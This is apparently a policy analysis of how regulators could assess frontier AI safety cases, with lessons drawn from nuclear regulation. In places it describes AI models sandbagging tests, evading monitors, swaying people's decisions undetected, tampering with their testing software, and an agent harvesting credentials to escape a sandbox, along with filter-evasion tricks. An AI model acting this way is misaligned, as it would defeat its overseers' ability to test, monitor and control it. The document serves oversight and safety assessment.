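| Subject | Draft principle | Question for the assessor to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The developer names the decision that the case supports and the person who will take it. | What would the developer do differently if the assessor rejected the case? |
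| Property claimed | The developer defines the harm, its threshold and any limit to particular causes, and words the main claim the same way throughout. | What is the smallest incident that would prove the claim false? |
| System | The developer describes every component that affects what the model can do or what people can see of it, and marks the ones it tested. | Which parts of the deployed system were absent from the tests? |
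| Setting | The developer lists who may use the system, for which tasks, with what access and under whose supervision. | What is the most damaging action that a permitted use would allow? |
| Expiry | The developer sets an end date and measurable conditions that would end the case sooner, and names someone to act on them. | Which planned change to the system would end the case first? |

None of these principles requires a new experiment. Google DeepMind could probably have met most of them by writing down decisions it had already made.

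### Whether the conclusion follows

An assessor can test an argument's logic before looking at the evidence. She assumes that every supporting statement is true and asks whether the claim could still be false. If it could, better evidence for those statements will not fix the argument.

In its diagram, Google DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm. If scheming can cause severe harm only when a model has both stealth and situational awareness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one of them, it follows only that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. A misaligned model might still do damage without hiding anything. Adding "by scheming" to the claim would repair the logic but narrow the claim, so the company would need another argument for the remaining risks.

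The reviewers also object to the either-or form of the second branch and would prefer the developer to show that the model lacks both abilities. They argue that a model with awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight, and that a model with stealth but no awareness could find what it needs to know in its prompt. These are good objections, but they apply to the first branch, because if severe harm did require both abilities, lacking either one would be enough.

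The either-or form can still make a case look more robust to faulty tests than it is, because sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, could invalidate both sets of tests at once. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found that it had done nothing to rule it out.

A principle on logic could require the developer to explain, for each step, why the supporting statements are together enough to establish the claim. The explanation should cover the step from a test result to a claim about the model, for which Google DeepMind gave no argument. Nine of its 11 awareness tests essentially check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests, on covering tracks and evading a monitor, gave the claim meaningful support. They concluded that the results moderately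 supported the claim that the model does badly on tasks like these, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. They gave these judgements in words because they considered numerical estimates too subjective.

### Premises that rest on a comparison

Much of the first branch depends on a comparison with human employees. Google DeepMind claims that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infers that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. In the diagram, the company bases the claim about people on "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper.

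They separate the comparison into three assumptions: ordinary oversight has been enough to stop severe harm by insiders, companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as employees, and AI agents and employees are alike in the ways that matter for oversight. They cite the CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital's trading loss against the first assumption, but both were accidents. They mention only in passing a better counter-example, the trader at the French bank Société Générale who deliberately hid unauthorised positions that cost the bank about €4.9 billion in 2008. He had to deceive people, but he probably did not need the stealth of the most skilled humans.

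The reviewers also describe ways in which a model could cause severe harm without stealth. In one, a researcher runs a test in a sandbox that mistakenly has a privileged account and open internet access. The agent collects passwords and sets itself up on an outside server. It would need hacking skill and the ability to plan, while stealth and situational awareness would help but not be necessary. Three months after the review appeared, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, so this kind of route is realistic, though the incident does not show that it leads to severe harm. Such routes count heavily against the broad claim in Google DeepMind's diagram and less against a claim limited to scheming.

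Google DeepMind itself raised doubts about the other two assumptions. It noted that AI agents may act too fast for human reviewers, that they may produce more code than people can check, and that companies have economic reasons to oversee them less closely. One of its stealth tests, from the second branch of the case, adds to these doubts and so weakens a premise of the first branch. In that test, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

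When an argument relies on a comparison, the developer should therefore list the ways the two things must be alike and give evidence for each. The assessor should ask which of the developer's own results count against the comparison. She would have found the test on swaying decisions by asking that question, without any research outside the case.

### Handling defeaters

Two reviewers each checked the logic of one branch and then criticised each other's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already identified. The company was fairly good at finding doubts about its own case but did much less to resolve them. It described the doubts as important but still expected the case to hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

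Some defeaters are reasons to think a claim is false, as the Société Générale loss is for the claim about human employees. Others only remove the support for a claim. For example, if a model was sandbagging, the assessor can learn little from its low scores, but the model might still be harmless. The developer has to abandon or narrow a false claim but may be able to save an unsupported one with better evidence.

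The reviewers are inconsistent about whether a finished case can contain unresolved doubts, or defeaters. The body of the review allows them if the developer has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk, but the advice to developers says a completed case should have none. An assessment principle should follow the body of the review. If regulators required a case to have no remaining doubts, a developer could benefit from not looking for them, and Google DeepMind would have done better to omit the ten it found.

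A suitable principle would be for the developer to record every serious doubt and then answer it with evidence, narrow the claim to avoid it, or have a named person accept the remaining risk. For example, agents might act faster than their overseers. The developer might present trials in which monitors stopped harmful actions in time, or limit the claim to uses in which a person approves each action. Alternatively, a senior manager might sign a statement of how much damage an agent could do before anyone stepped in and why the company accepts that risk.

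The assessor should ask which doubt would most damage the case if it were true, and what the developer did about it. A case that lists no doubts should make the assessor suspicious. One trap described in ONR's guide is a diagram that claims all identified hazards are acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to a log, when the real argument is less tidy. To avoid the same problem with doubts, the assessor should read some of the entries in full rather than rely on the number the developer has closed.

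### Testing reasoning without prescribing a notation

The reviewers describe several findings as failures to comply with Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a method for setting out safety arguments. Most of these are real faults in reasoning, such as undefined terms. The either-or argument is an exception, because its logic can be sound even though CAE guidance discourages the form. An assessor who enforced every CAE rule would make a developer redraw a valid step.

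Feakins and colleagues use another notation, Goal Structuring Notation, and cite 2014 evidence that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases written in it. They criticise an AI safety case written in CAE because it gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two. Google DeepMind's reviewers found the same fault in the company's own safety case. An assessor could find it in either notation, or in ordinary prose, by asking why the evidence supports the claim.

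A standard format has some advantages. The reviewers want developers to provide a structured case so that outsiders do not have to piece the argument together from papers and model cards. With so few frontier developers, a shared format would also make their cases easier to compare. But the diagram Google DeepMind provided caused confusion because its claims went further than those in the text. ONR, which lets the dutyholder choose the notation, quotes Kelly's warning that nobody can judge an argument by its "node-count or number of colours used".

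An AI regulator could get most of the benefits by asking developers to number their claims and to state, for each one, the reasoning, the evidence and where to find it. They could use a diagram, a table or numbered paragraphs. Whatever notation a case uses, it is at fault if the assessor cannot start from any test result and find every claim that depends on it.

### Covering the whole life of a model

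A developer could satisfy all these principles with a case it wrote in the week before release. Such a case would be open to Feakins and colleagues' objection that developers rely too heavily on tests at release. Frontier AI safety cases that do mention earlier stages tend to do so briefly. Clymer and colleagues, for example, tied the safety case to a "deployment window" and only suggested that developers could adapt it to decisions about training.

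In established safety engineering, the developer eliminates hazards where it can, reduces the risk from the rest and tracks them in a hazard log. A risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Google DeepMind described three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions), but its reviewers found no hazard log, no severity ratings and no argument that the list was complete.

Some design decisions are hard to make up for at release. Feakins and colleagues mention designs that perform better but make a model's step-by-step reasoning harder for people to follow. Once a company has trained such a model, its staff can't monitor that reasoning as well, even if the model scores well on tests. Any argument about the design should therefore happen before training begins.

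A principle on the whole life of a model would require the developer to start the safety case before training and carry it forward. The records might look like this:

| Stage | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Before training | Expected hazards, design choices that affect them, and safer options it rejected |
| During training | Test results at set points, incidents, changes to data or rewards, and who allowed the run to continue |
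| Before internal use and before public release | The full argument for that use, including doubts left over from earlier stages |
| In use | Incidents, changes to tools or access, and regular checks against the expiry conditions |
| Withdrawal | What outlasts the model, such as products that contain its code |

The assessor would ask which decisions before release reduced a hazard, and how the developer knows those decisions worked. She would also need to see how the developer controls changes, because test results for one version do not automatically apply to the next. Google DeepMind's reviewers also make this point and add that a model in internal use might be able to tamper with the software that tests it.

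Feakins and colleagues' worked example shows how easily such a record can go wrong. A model learns about chemical and biological weapons from its training data. The developer cannot remove all of that material, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, then adds a second method, deliberative alignment. Finally, the risk owner may accept that training on human feedback has made the model more sycophantic. But sycophancy is a separate hazard, and nobody in the example estimates or accepts the remaining chance that the model helps someone build a weapon. A log with one entry for each hazard would have shown the omission.

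Developers cannot list all of a model's hazards before they know what it can do, but they can foresee many of them because they train models for particular purposes. A developer that trains a model to find software vulnerabilities should expect a risk of cyberattacks. ONR accepts that an early design case consists mostly of intentions, and an AI developer's first hazard log could be just as provisional.

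Dividing the case into stages could also break up the argument, a concern Feakins and colleagues raise about the separate "pretraining safety case" proposed by Hilton and colleagues. ONR's experience suggests that the problem is manageable. In its guide, ONR gives examples of separate safety reports for design, construction and operation, and expects each stage to build on the one before. The dutyholder should resolve any open issues before moving on, or justify proceeding and have a plan to resolve them.

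Record-keeping could also turn into the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave found in military aviation. A developer might document hundreds of careful decisions without showing that any of them made the model safer. The assessor should therefore give little weight to a decision unless the developer has tested its effect, for example by comparing models trained with and without certain data. Such comparisons are expensive for the largest models, so much of this evidence will come from smaller ones, and the developer will have to argue that the results also hold for the large model.

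Redoing the work for every update would be hard to sustain. A developer should keep one record for each newly trained model and add only the changes for later versions, unless a change affects a hazard or an expiry condition. Companies that build on somebody else's model should be allowed to say if they have no access to its training history, provided they treat the missing history as an unresolved uncertainty and test more thoroughly.

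The most serious obstacle is that few assessors have any say before a model is released. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework requires adequate security for a dangerous model's weights even during further development, but it does not test whether safeguards have made the risk acceptable until deployment. The European Commission can ask for a developer's records but does not license training runs, so its assessors would usually read about an early decision long after the company had acted on it.

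The principle is still worth adopting, because a developer that knows it will have to show its early decisions has a reason to think about them at the time. It should apply only to training that starts after it takes effect. If regulators demanded records for older models, developers would have to reconstruct their reasons, and ONR already treats arguments added after a decision as a sign of a poor safety case. For older models, an assessor would do better to ask for more testing.

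## Deciding which claims a developer may make for a general-purpose model

Even a clearly worded claim can be stronger than any evidence could support. British nuclear inspectors address this partly by limiting what a dutyholder may claim. According to ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide that supplements the principles, the best claim anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system is one failure in 10,000 demands. An AI regulator could set similar limits to keep exaggerated claims out of safety cases, but it would first have to decide what a claim about a general-purpose model can cover.

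### Claims about uses that nobody can list

A reactor's protection system only has to shut the reactor down when a reading passes a set limit. Engineers know roughly what readings it will receive, so "one failure in 10,000 demands" has a definite meaning. In contrast, the safety case sketched in *Safety cases for frontier AI* assumes that many users interact with the model in an open-ended way. A demand on such a model could be a single question, a conversation or a week of work by an agent. At one failure per million conversations, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would fail 100 times a day. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how serious the failures are, which could be anything from rude answers to usable plans for an attack.

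The usual solution is to make a separate claim for each type of harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how this works for cyberattacks. It divides total risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and then divides cyber risk into scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", a higher tier of attacker.

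Such claims are testable, but they can leave some harms uncovered. The developer also has to show that it has found every major type of harm, and that risks which are acceptable individually are still acceptable together. If ten independent harms each have a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is almost 10%. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on third parties, including governments, to confirm that the list of harms is complete. They call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

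They also advise developers to test at least the "easiest" scenarios, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. If the model cannot help there, they argue, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This reasoning is weaker for skilled attackers. A model that cannot turn a beginner into a hacker might still save a professional team weeks of work, and they call for future research on larger and more frequent attacks. Guidance should therefore require developers to list the attackers and harms that each claim leaves out.

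### Four kinds of claim

Goemans and colleagues distinguish inability claims from control claims, which are about safeguards, and trustworthiness claims, which are about the model's own dispositions. Developers can also claim that a model adds little to the risk from what is already available.

| Claim | What the developer asserts | What would show it is false | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
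| Inability | The model cannot do what the harm requires, even without safeguards. | Someone gets the model to do it by a method open to the attackers the claim covers. | When new tools, prompting methods or training could improve its performance |
| Safeguards | The model may be capable, but measures around it keep the harm acceptably unlikely. | Attackers get past the measures more often or more quickly than the claim allows. | When the safeguards or the users change, or someone publishes a new way round them |
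| Disposition | The model could cause the harm but will consistently behave well. | It attempts the harm in realistic conditions, even if a safeguard stops it. | After any further training, or in a role unlike those tested |
| Low added risk | The model adds little to the harm that people could already cause. | People with the model do clearly better than people with existing tools. | When the existing tools change or become harder to get |

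An inability claim can be enough on its own to support the safety case for a named harm, as long as the model falls well short of the dangerous level. The testers need to try as hard as the strongest attacker the claim covers. For skilled attackers, Goemans and colleagues expect developers to give the model tools and fine-tune it on relevant examples. Even then, a hostile state might have a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train it on. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold conservatively, so that the model would still not be dangerous if it improved somewhat in real use. A model that scores just below the threshold needs safeguards as well.

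An inability claim can become false without the model changing, because outsiders may find better ways of using it. The developer of a hosted model can respond by adding safeguards or withdrawing it. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot recall the copies, so an expiry date does little good. That developer would have to argue that the model will stay harmless for as long as people use it. This is a forecast about tools that do not exist yet, and an assessor should accept it only for models far below the threshold.

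A developer can base a case about misuse of a hosted service on safeguard claims. Clymer's view that companies can already give high assurance against chemical and biological misuse relies on such a claim. The developer has to state how much failure the claim allows, because "our safeguards prevent misuse" becomes false the first time anyone gets past a filter. An assessor could test a claim that a skilled attacker would need at least 100 hours to extract a full set of instructions, and that the developer would close the account before then. A safeguard claim cannot support the release of a model's weights if the people who download them can remove the safeguards.

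A safety case about severe harm should not rest on a disposition claim alone, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Gemini models occasionally misbehave in simulations, which rules out a claim that they never misbehave. Good dispositions can still support a safeguard claim, because monitors have less to catch when a model rarely misbehaves.

Low-added-risk claims can mislead when the baseline includes other companies' recent models. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each model raises attackers' success rate by a tenth compared with the one before. Every company can honestly claim a small increase, but the success rate ends up 61% higher. Two companies could also use each other's models as baselines. A regulator can prevent both problems by fixing the baseline at what people could do with internet search and freely downloadable models on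 a stated date, and keeping that date for several years. A low-added-risk claim could then be enough on its own for a model that is no more dangerous than one already free to download, since withholding the new model would protect almost nobody. For a model more dangerous than the baseline, the developer needs one of the other claims.

### ONR's limits for software

Unless a dutyholder provides a robust justification, ONR lets it claim only that a computer-based system will fail in no more than about three of every ten demands, which is hardly any protection. ONR chose this figure so that anyone claiming even one failure in ten would clearly have to go through the full justification procedure. The better claims a dutyholder may make depend on how important the system is to safety.

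| Class of system | Initial acceptable claim | Best claim if the system meets the assessment criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

The limits exist because software fails differently from simple hardware. Pumps mostly fail at random, so a second pump protects well against the failure of the first. Software fails when certain inputs trigger a fault in it, so a second copy given the same inputs will probably fail at the same time. Engineers also cannot test every combination of inputs to a complex system. ONR therefore wants the case for software to rest mainly on how the supplier designed and checked it, with statistical tests as support.

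Failures that affect several components at once also limit the reliability a dutyholder can claim for duplicated equipment. Under the 2014 principles, ONR generally accepts no claim better than one such common-cause failure in 100,000 demands for a simple system, and perhaps only one in 10,000 or 1,000 for a complex or novel one. ONR describes the first figure as its own judgement of what current data and methods can support, and may accept a better one in exceptional circumstances. The corresponding principle in the 2026 draft has no number, but ONR still warns that common-cause failure limits reliability however many duplicates there are.

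The designers of the Sizewell B power station needed protection that would fail only once in 10 million demands, which is more reliable than any single computer system could be. They combined a primary system rated at about one failure in 1,000 demands with a secondary system rated at one in 10,000. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems fail independently, and the designers justified it by pointing out that the secondary system was simple hardware. Despite significant research, ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent. It normally expects a simple hardware backup when a failure could release a large amount of radioactive material and the protection must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. It may accept two different computer systems instead after a fuller examination.

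A dutyholder needs two kinds of evidence to claim more than the default for any computer-based system. "Production excellence" means showing that the supplier followed accepted standards, managed quality and tested every function. "Independent confidence-building" means that people outside the supplier examine the finished product, preferably with different methods. ONR can ask for less of one kind if the other is stronger, but both have to be sound. If the independent team finds many faults, the dutyholder has to correct them, look for similar errors throughout the production process, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

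### Practical elimination

For the worst accidents, ONR asks for more than a low failure rate. Under draft principle KP.3, the dutyholder should show that it has "practically eliminated" any sequence of events that could lead to a large or early release of radioactive material. A large release would require off-site protective measures with no limit in time or area. An early release happens before such measures can take effect.

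The dutyholder must show either that the sequence is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that safety measures make it extremely unlikely. For the second option, ONR wants evidence of extremely low frequencies and of suitable measures at each stage, from preventing abnormal operation to managing a severe accident. A very small calculated probability is not enough without good engineering. ONR says the full demonstration may not be proportionate for every facility.

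Some components, such as a reactor's main pressure vessel, fail so rarely that there is little data to calculate a failure frequency. ONR allows a "highest reliability" claim for them, based on engineering judgement. The dutyholder has to show that the component is as free of defects as possible and can tolerate any that remain. The dutyholder must also understand the science thoroughly and have evidence that the component would withstand the most demanding conditions. ONR prefers designs that do not depend on such claims, which it says dutyholders typically make only for robust passive structures.

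### What an AI regulator can borrow

ONR's numbers do not apply to AI. About 46,000 tests without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands with 99% confidence, but only under ONR's conditions. The tests must be a random sample of the demands the system will meet in use, and the system must start each test in the same state. With AI, attackers deliberately look for requests that the testers missed, and an agent with a memory starts each task in a different state.

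AI developers have an advantage over reactor operators because their models get an enormous amount of ordinary use. A company could measure how often its coding agent deletes the wrong file and make a sound numerical claim about it. It has no comparable record of people trying to build biological weapons with a model's help, or of models trying to escape their developers' control. The failure rate among ordinary users is little evidence of how often either attempt would succeed.

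Practical elimination applies to AI only where a barrier works regardless of what the model does. For example, a model on a computer with no network connection cannot send an email, although a person could still carry its output elsewhere. For most AI harms, a developer would have to show that the harm is extremely infrequent, and there is no data to calculate its frequency from. A highest reliability claim does not solve this problem, because it depends on a material that engineers understand and can inspect. Nobody can yet scan a neural network for defects as an engineer scans a weld. Guidance should therefore not let developers claim to have practically eliminated a behaviour by training.

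The way ONR uses its limits is more useful than the figures themselves. An AI regulator could set limits on wording:

| What the developer wants to claim | Limit on the claim |
|---|---|
| The harm cannot happen, or there is no risk | Only if a barrier rules the harm out whatever the model does |
| The harm has a stated probability | Only with a defined unit of use and data from comparable use |
| A safeguard is effective | Little or no credit without good development records and independent checks of the final version |
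| Several safeguards are better than one | No more credit than for the best of them, unless the developer shows that one attack would not defeat them all |

The limit on combined safeguards follows ONR's treatment of minor computer systems that each reduce a risk slightly. When several of these systems act in one sequence of events, the dutyholder should not claim a combined failure rate better than about one in ten, unless it justifies them as full safety systems. Suppose an AI developer has a filter on requests, a model trained to refuse and a filter on answers, and each stops 90% of attacks. If these failed independently, one attack in 1,000 would succeed. But if the same trick, such as writing the request in a rare language, gets past all three, the figure could be close to one in ten.

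ONR's fixed limits deny designers credit for real improvements, but they also push them towards a different kind of protection, such as the hardware backup at Sizewell B. For an AI developer, that might mean withholding an agent's access to dangerous systems instead of adding a fourth filter. The regulator should still allow exceptions, as ONR does by accepting that future advances in software engineering could justify a better figure.

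### Rewriting "poses no risk"

The template by Goemans and colleagues includes a claim that the AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". It treats novel attacks separately because a developer can list conventional attacks and test the model on them, but can't list attacks that nobody has thought of. The evidence for the claim is instead that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can take the model offline quickly.

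All of this could be true of a model that makes a new kind of attack possible tomorrow. Adding the argument that Feakins and colleagues found missing would not help, because no argument could show that good monitoring means "no risk". ONR tells inspectors to reject a much narrower absolute claim, that a system detects 100% of its own faults. In their explanation, Goemans and colleagues say more modestly that monitoring aims to keep the risk from novel attacks acceptable. They also note that harm might occur before the developer can react, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model.

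*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the same template to compare absolute claims with bounded ones. The bounded claim is that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a set amount of damage or number of deaths is at most a stated percentage. A developer may be able to support this weaker claim with more confidence, but high confidence is still hard to reach. For a fragment of the template with just seven components, the paper calculates that 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each one, assuming that the components are independent and all have to hold.

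Their version is a clear improvement, but the developer would still need frequency data to justify the percentage. A claim that compares two groups of people avoids this difficulty, because a trial can measure the difference between them. For a fictional model, it might read:

*Until 30 June 2027, access to version 4.1 through the developer's service will not make a group of cybersecurity apprentices materially more likely to disable a hospital's or utility's computers for over 24 hours by a novel method than internet search and ordinary security tools would.*

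| Part | Definition in the safety case | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Up to five people who pass an apprentice-level test but fail the next level | Whether the people in the trial had these skills |
| Harm | Loss of service for over 24 hours, using a technique absent from a named public catalogue dated 1 January 2027 | Whether outside specialists agree that the exercises need such a technique |
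| Baseline | A similar group with internet search and ordinary security tools but no frontier model | Whether both groups had the same time, pay and motivation |
| Access level | The hosted service with web browsing and code execution, and no access to weights or fine-tuning; the trial runs with safeguards off | Whether any customer has more access than this |
| Model version | Version 4.1 with a fixed list of tools and instructions | Whether the tested version is the one in service |
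| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or sooner if the tools, training or access change, or if someone uses the model in a novel attack | Who watches for these events and can withdraw the claim |

The developer also has to define "materially", for instance as at least five more successes per 100 exercises. The assessor can then say what result would make the claim false, which she could not do for a claim of "no risk".

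Better wording cannot remove one limitation of the trial, which is that specialists design the exercises and so include only attacks that somebody has already thought of. The trial measures whether the model helps people find methods that are new to them and absent from the catalogue, and the developer has to argue that this predicts its usefulness for attacks that are new to everyone. Monitoring is therefore still necessary, but it should support a separate claim. For example, the developer could claim that it can close an attacker's account within an hour of discovering a novel attack and withdraw the model within a day. The assessor can check this by watching a drill and asking who has the authority to withdraw a profitable model, including at weekends.

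The narrower claim also leaves gaps in the template. Every attack is either conventional or novel, so the two original claims together covered all attacks. After the rewrite, no claim covers novel attacks by experienced criminals, by thieves who steal the weights, or by agents acting without a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues treated autonomous attacks as speculative in 2024, but after the break-in at Hugging Face, a developer needs a claim about them. For agents that capable, it would have to be a safeguard claim. The developer should add a claim for each gap or have a named person accept the remaining risk. It should not ignore the gaps and conclude that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

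### Related models and modified models

A developer that sells a model in several sizes will want one safety case for all of them. An inability claim for the largest model can usually cover the smaller ones if they had similar training and have the same tools. A small model trained specifically to find software flaws is an exception, because it might beat the largest model at that task. Safeguard and disposition claims need testing on each model, since a smaller version may respond differently to the same attack.

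Claims about future models need a measurable limit. For example, a claim could cover a successor only if the successor scores below a stated level on the same tests, with the same tools and access. The developer would run those tests before relying on the claim.

When a dutyholder modifies safety software, ONR expects it to analyse the effect on the system's safety functions and test the new version on equipment identical to the installed system. The effort should match the importance of the change. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule for new tools. For example, a developer that gives its model a web browser should repeat the inability tests with the browser attached, but need not repeat tests of knowledge that the browser could not affect.

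The effects of fine-tuning are harder to limit because it can alter behaviour the developer did not mean to change. Disposition claims should lapse after any fine-tuning until the developer has tested the new version. Inability claims should lapse for any ability the training could plausibly improve. If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer has to test what a malicious customer could achieve with data that gets past its checks, or exclude those customers from the claim.

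A company that builds a product on another developer's model can rely on the developer's claim only within its stated limits. ONR has a similar problem with ready-made electronic devices, which a dutyholder often cannot justify using without significant information from the manufacturer. A company that connects a model to a hospital's records therefore needs to know which tools and safeguards the developer assumed. If the developer will not tell it, the company has to make and test its own claim.

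### Internal use before release

Claims written for the public service often do not fit the developer's internal use of the model. Staff may use the model without its filters, connect it to the company's source code, and work on a network that also holds the model's weights. A comparison with internet search is irrelevant if the main danger is that an agent sabotages the company's research. A claim about internal use has to cover the agent's own actions, dishonest employees, and intruders who gain access to the agent.

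Claims about permissions are often the easiest to test. A developer might claim that for the next 30 days an agent working in a named set of files cannot change the monitoring software, copy the weights, or deploy code without a person's approval. "Cannot" is justified if the access controls work whatever the model does. The assessor can ask a skilled human to log in with the agent's permissions and try to do what the claim rules out, so the result does not depend on whether the model performed at its full ability. The test does not show whether the person approving the code would notice something harmful in it, so the developer needs separate evidence for that.

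Nuclear plants also start up in an order that would be sensible for internal use. Under the 2014 principles, ONR expects operators to complete as much testing as practicable before they bring in radioactive material. An AI developer could likewise give a new agent dummy passwords and a copy of the code before it gets access to the real passwords and code. ONR warns operators not to use these final tests as their main way of finding errors, and developers should not rely on internal use for that either. A developer that gives an agent access to its real systems mainly to find out what the agent can do has no basis yet for claiming that the access is safe.

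## Setting the tests for sufficient evidence

Once a developer has limited its claim to one model version, one group of users and one level of access, an assessor can test the claim, but she still has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. If she were assessing a reactor, she could consult engineering standards or practice at earlier plants, as ONR's inspectors do. Frontier AI has little of either, so the guidance has to provide tests she can apply to the evidence itself.

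### Six tests for each piece of evidence

| Test | What the assessor asks | A reason to discount the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | If the claim were false, would this result probably have been different? | The model failed for a reason that has nothing to do with the claim. |
| Elicitation | Did the testers try as hard as the people the claim covers would? | Scores were still rising when the testers stopped. |
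| Statistical power | How large an effect or failure rate could the test have missed? | The developer reports "no significant difference" and gives no interval. |
| Independence | Who chose, ran and scored the test, and who could have blocked the result? | The developer controlled all of these. |
| Reproducibility | Could another team get the same result from the description? | Another reasonable way of scoring gives a very different answer. |
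| Age | What has changed since the test in the model, its tools or the ways of using it? | The tested version is not the one in use. |

A good result on one test does not make up for a bad result on another. Evidence irrelevant to the claim adds nothing to the case, however many trials the developer ran. Running too few trials is a less serious fault, because the developer can often keep the evidence and make a weaker claim.

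How hard testers should push a model depends on the claim. For a claim about how the model behaves in ordinary use, they should give it the instructions and tools that real users would. For a claim that the model can't do something dangerous, they should match the effort of the strongest attacker the claim covers, including repeated attempts. In that case, the developer should also show how the score changed as the testers put in more effort. If the score levelled off long before they stopped, it is probably near the limit of what those methods can achieve. If it was still rising, it is only a minimum, so the developer needs a margin between it and the dangerous level.

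### What the developer has to report

An assessor needs more than a score to apply these tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should report about benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard's 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, test construction and scoring, elicitation, model performance, the baseline for comparison, and interpretation of the results.

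Most criteria have a minimum requirement and a fuller one. For example, a report must at least indicate whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence and disclose whether the developer set them before running the test. In the paper's example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against expert skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would only be a reason to test further, because the questions are multiple choice and easier than real laboratory work.

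*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded three reports from spring 2025 against the standard: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving full details of elicitation and stating the conditions that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. An assessor needs both to judge an inability claim.

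Small details in a test's format can change what readers conclude about a model. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's designers had the models pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

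All three graders helped to write STREAM, but they sent their findings to the companies for comment before completing them. The reports came out before STREAM did, so they don't show how developers respond to it. The problem extends beyond these three reports. *Evaluation Cards*, a more recent reporting scheme, found systematic gaps across 101,843 test results.

A regulator could require a complete STREAM record before it accepts a safety case for review. It should not treat the record as evidence of safety, because McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to judge reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could fully describe a weak test, such as one with ten easy questions. The first version of STREAM also leaves out trials with human participants and attacks by expert testers, so the regulator would have to write its own requirements for those. If details are too dangerous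 to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

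(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
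|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the approximation gives 30%) |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

ONR's figure of about 46,000 tests for the same 1 in 10,000 is higher because it gives 99% confidence. Failures also raise the number of tests needed. With one failure, a developer needs about 473 trials to support a rate of 1%. If the developer fixes the fault, it cannot leave out the failure and keep counting the earlier trials, because those were of a different version.

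The formula applies only to independent trials. A developer might run ten tasks 30 times each and report 300 trials without a failure. If the model does the same thing every time it is given the same task, the developer has effectively run ten trials, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. The assessor should therefore ask how many different tasks there were and how much the results varied between repeats.

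The trials must also be a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use, and deliberate misuse breaks this assumption. Suppose a safeguard fails for one in every 100,000 ways of wording a dangerous request. A tester who tries 30,000 wordings at random has a 74% chance of seeing no failure, and in that case can correctly report a rate below 1 in 10,000. An attacker whose software tries 300,000 wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can reuse that wording and post it online, and the safeguard will then fail almost every time until the developer notices.

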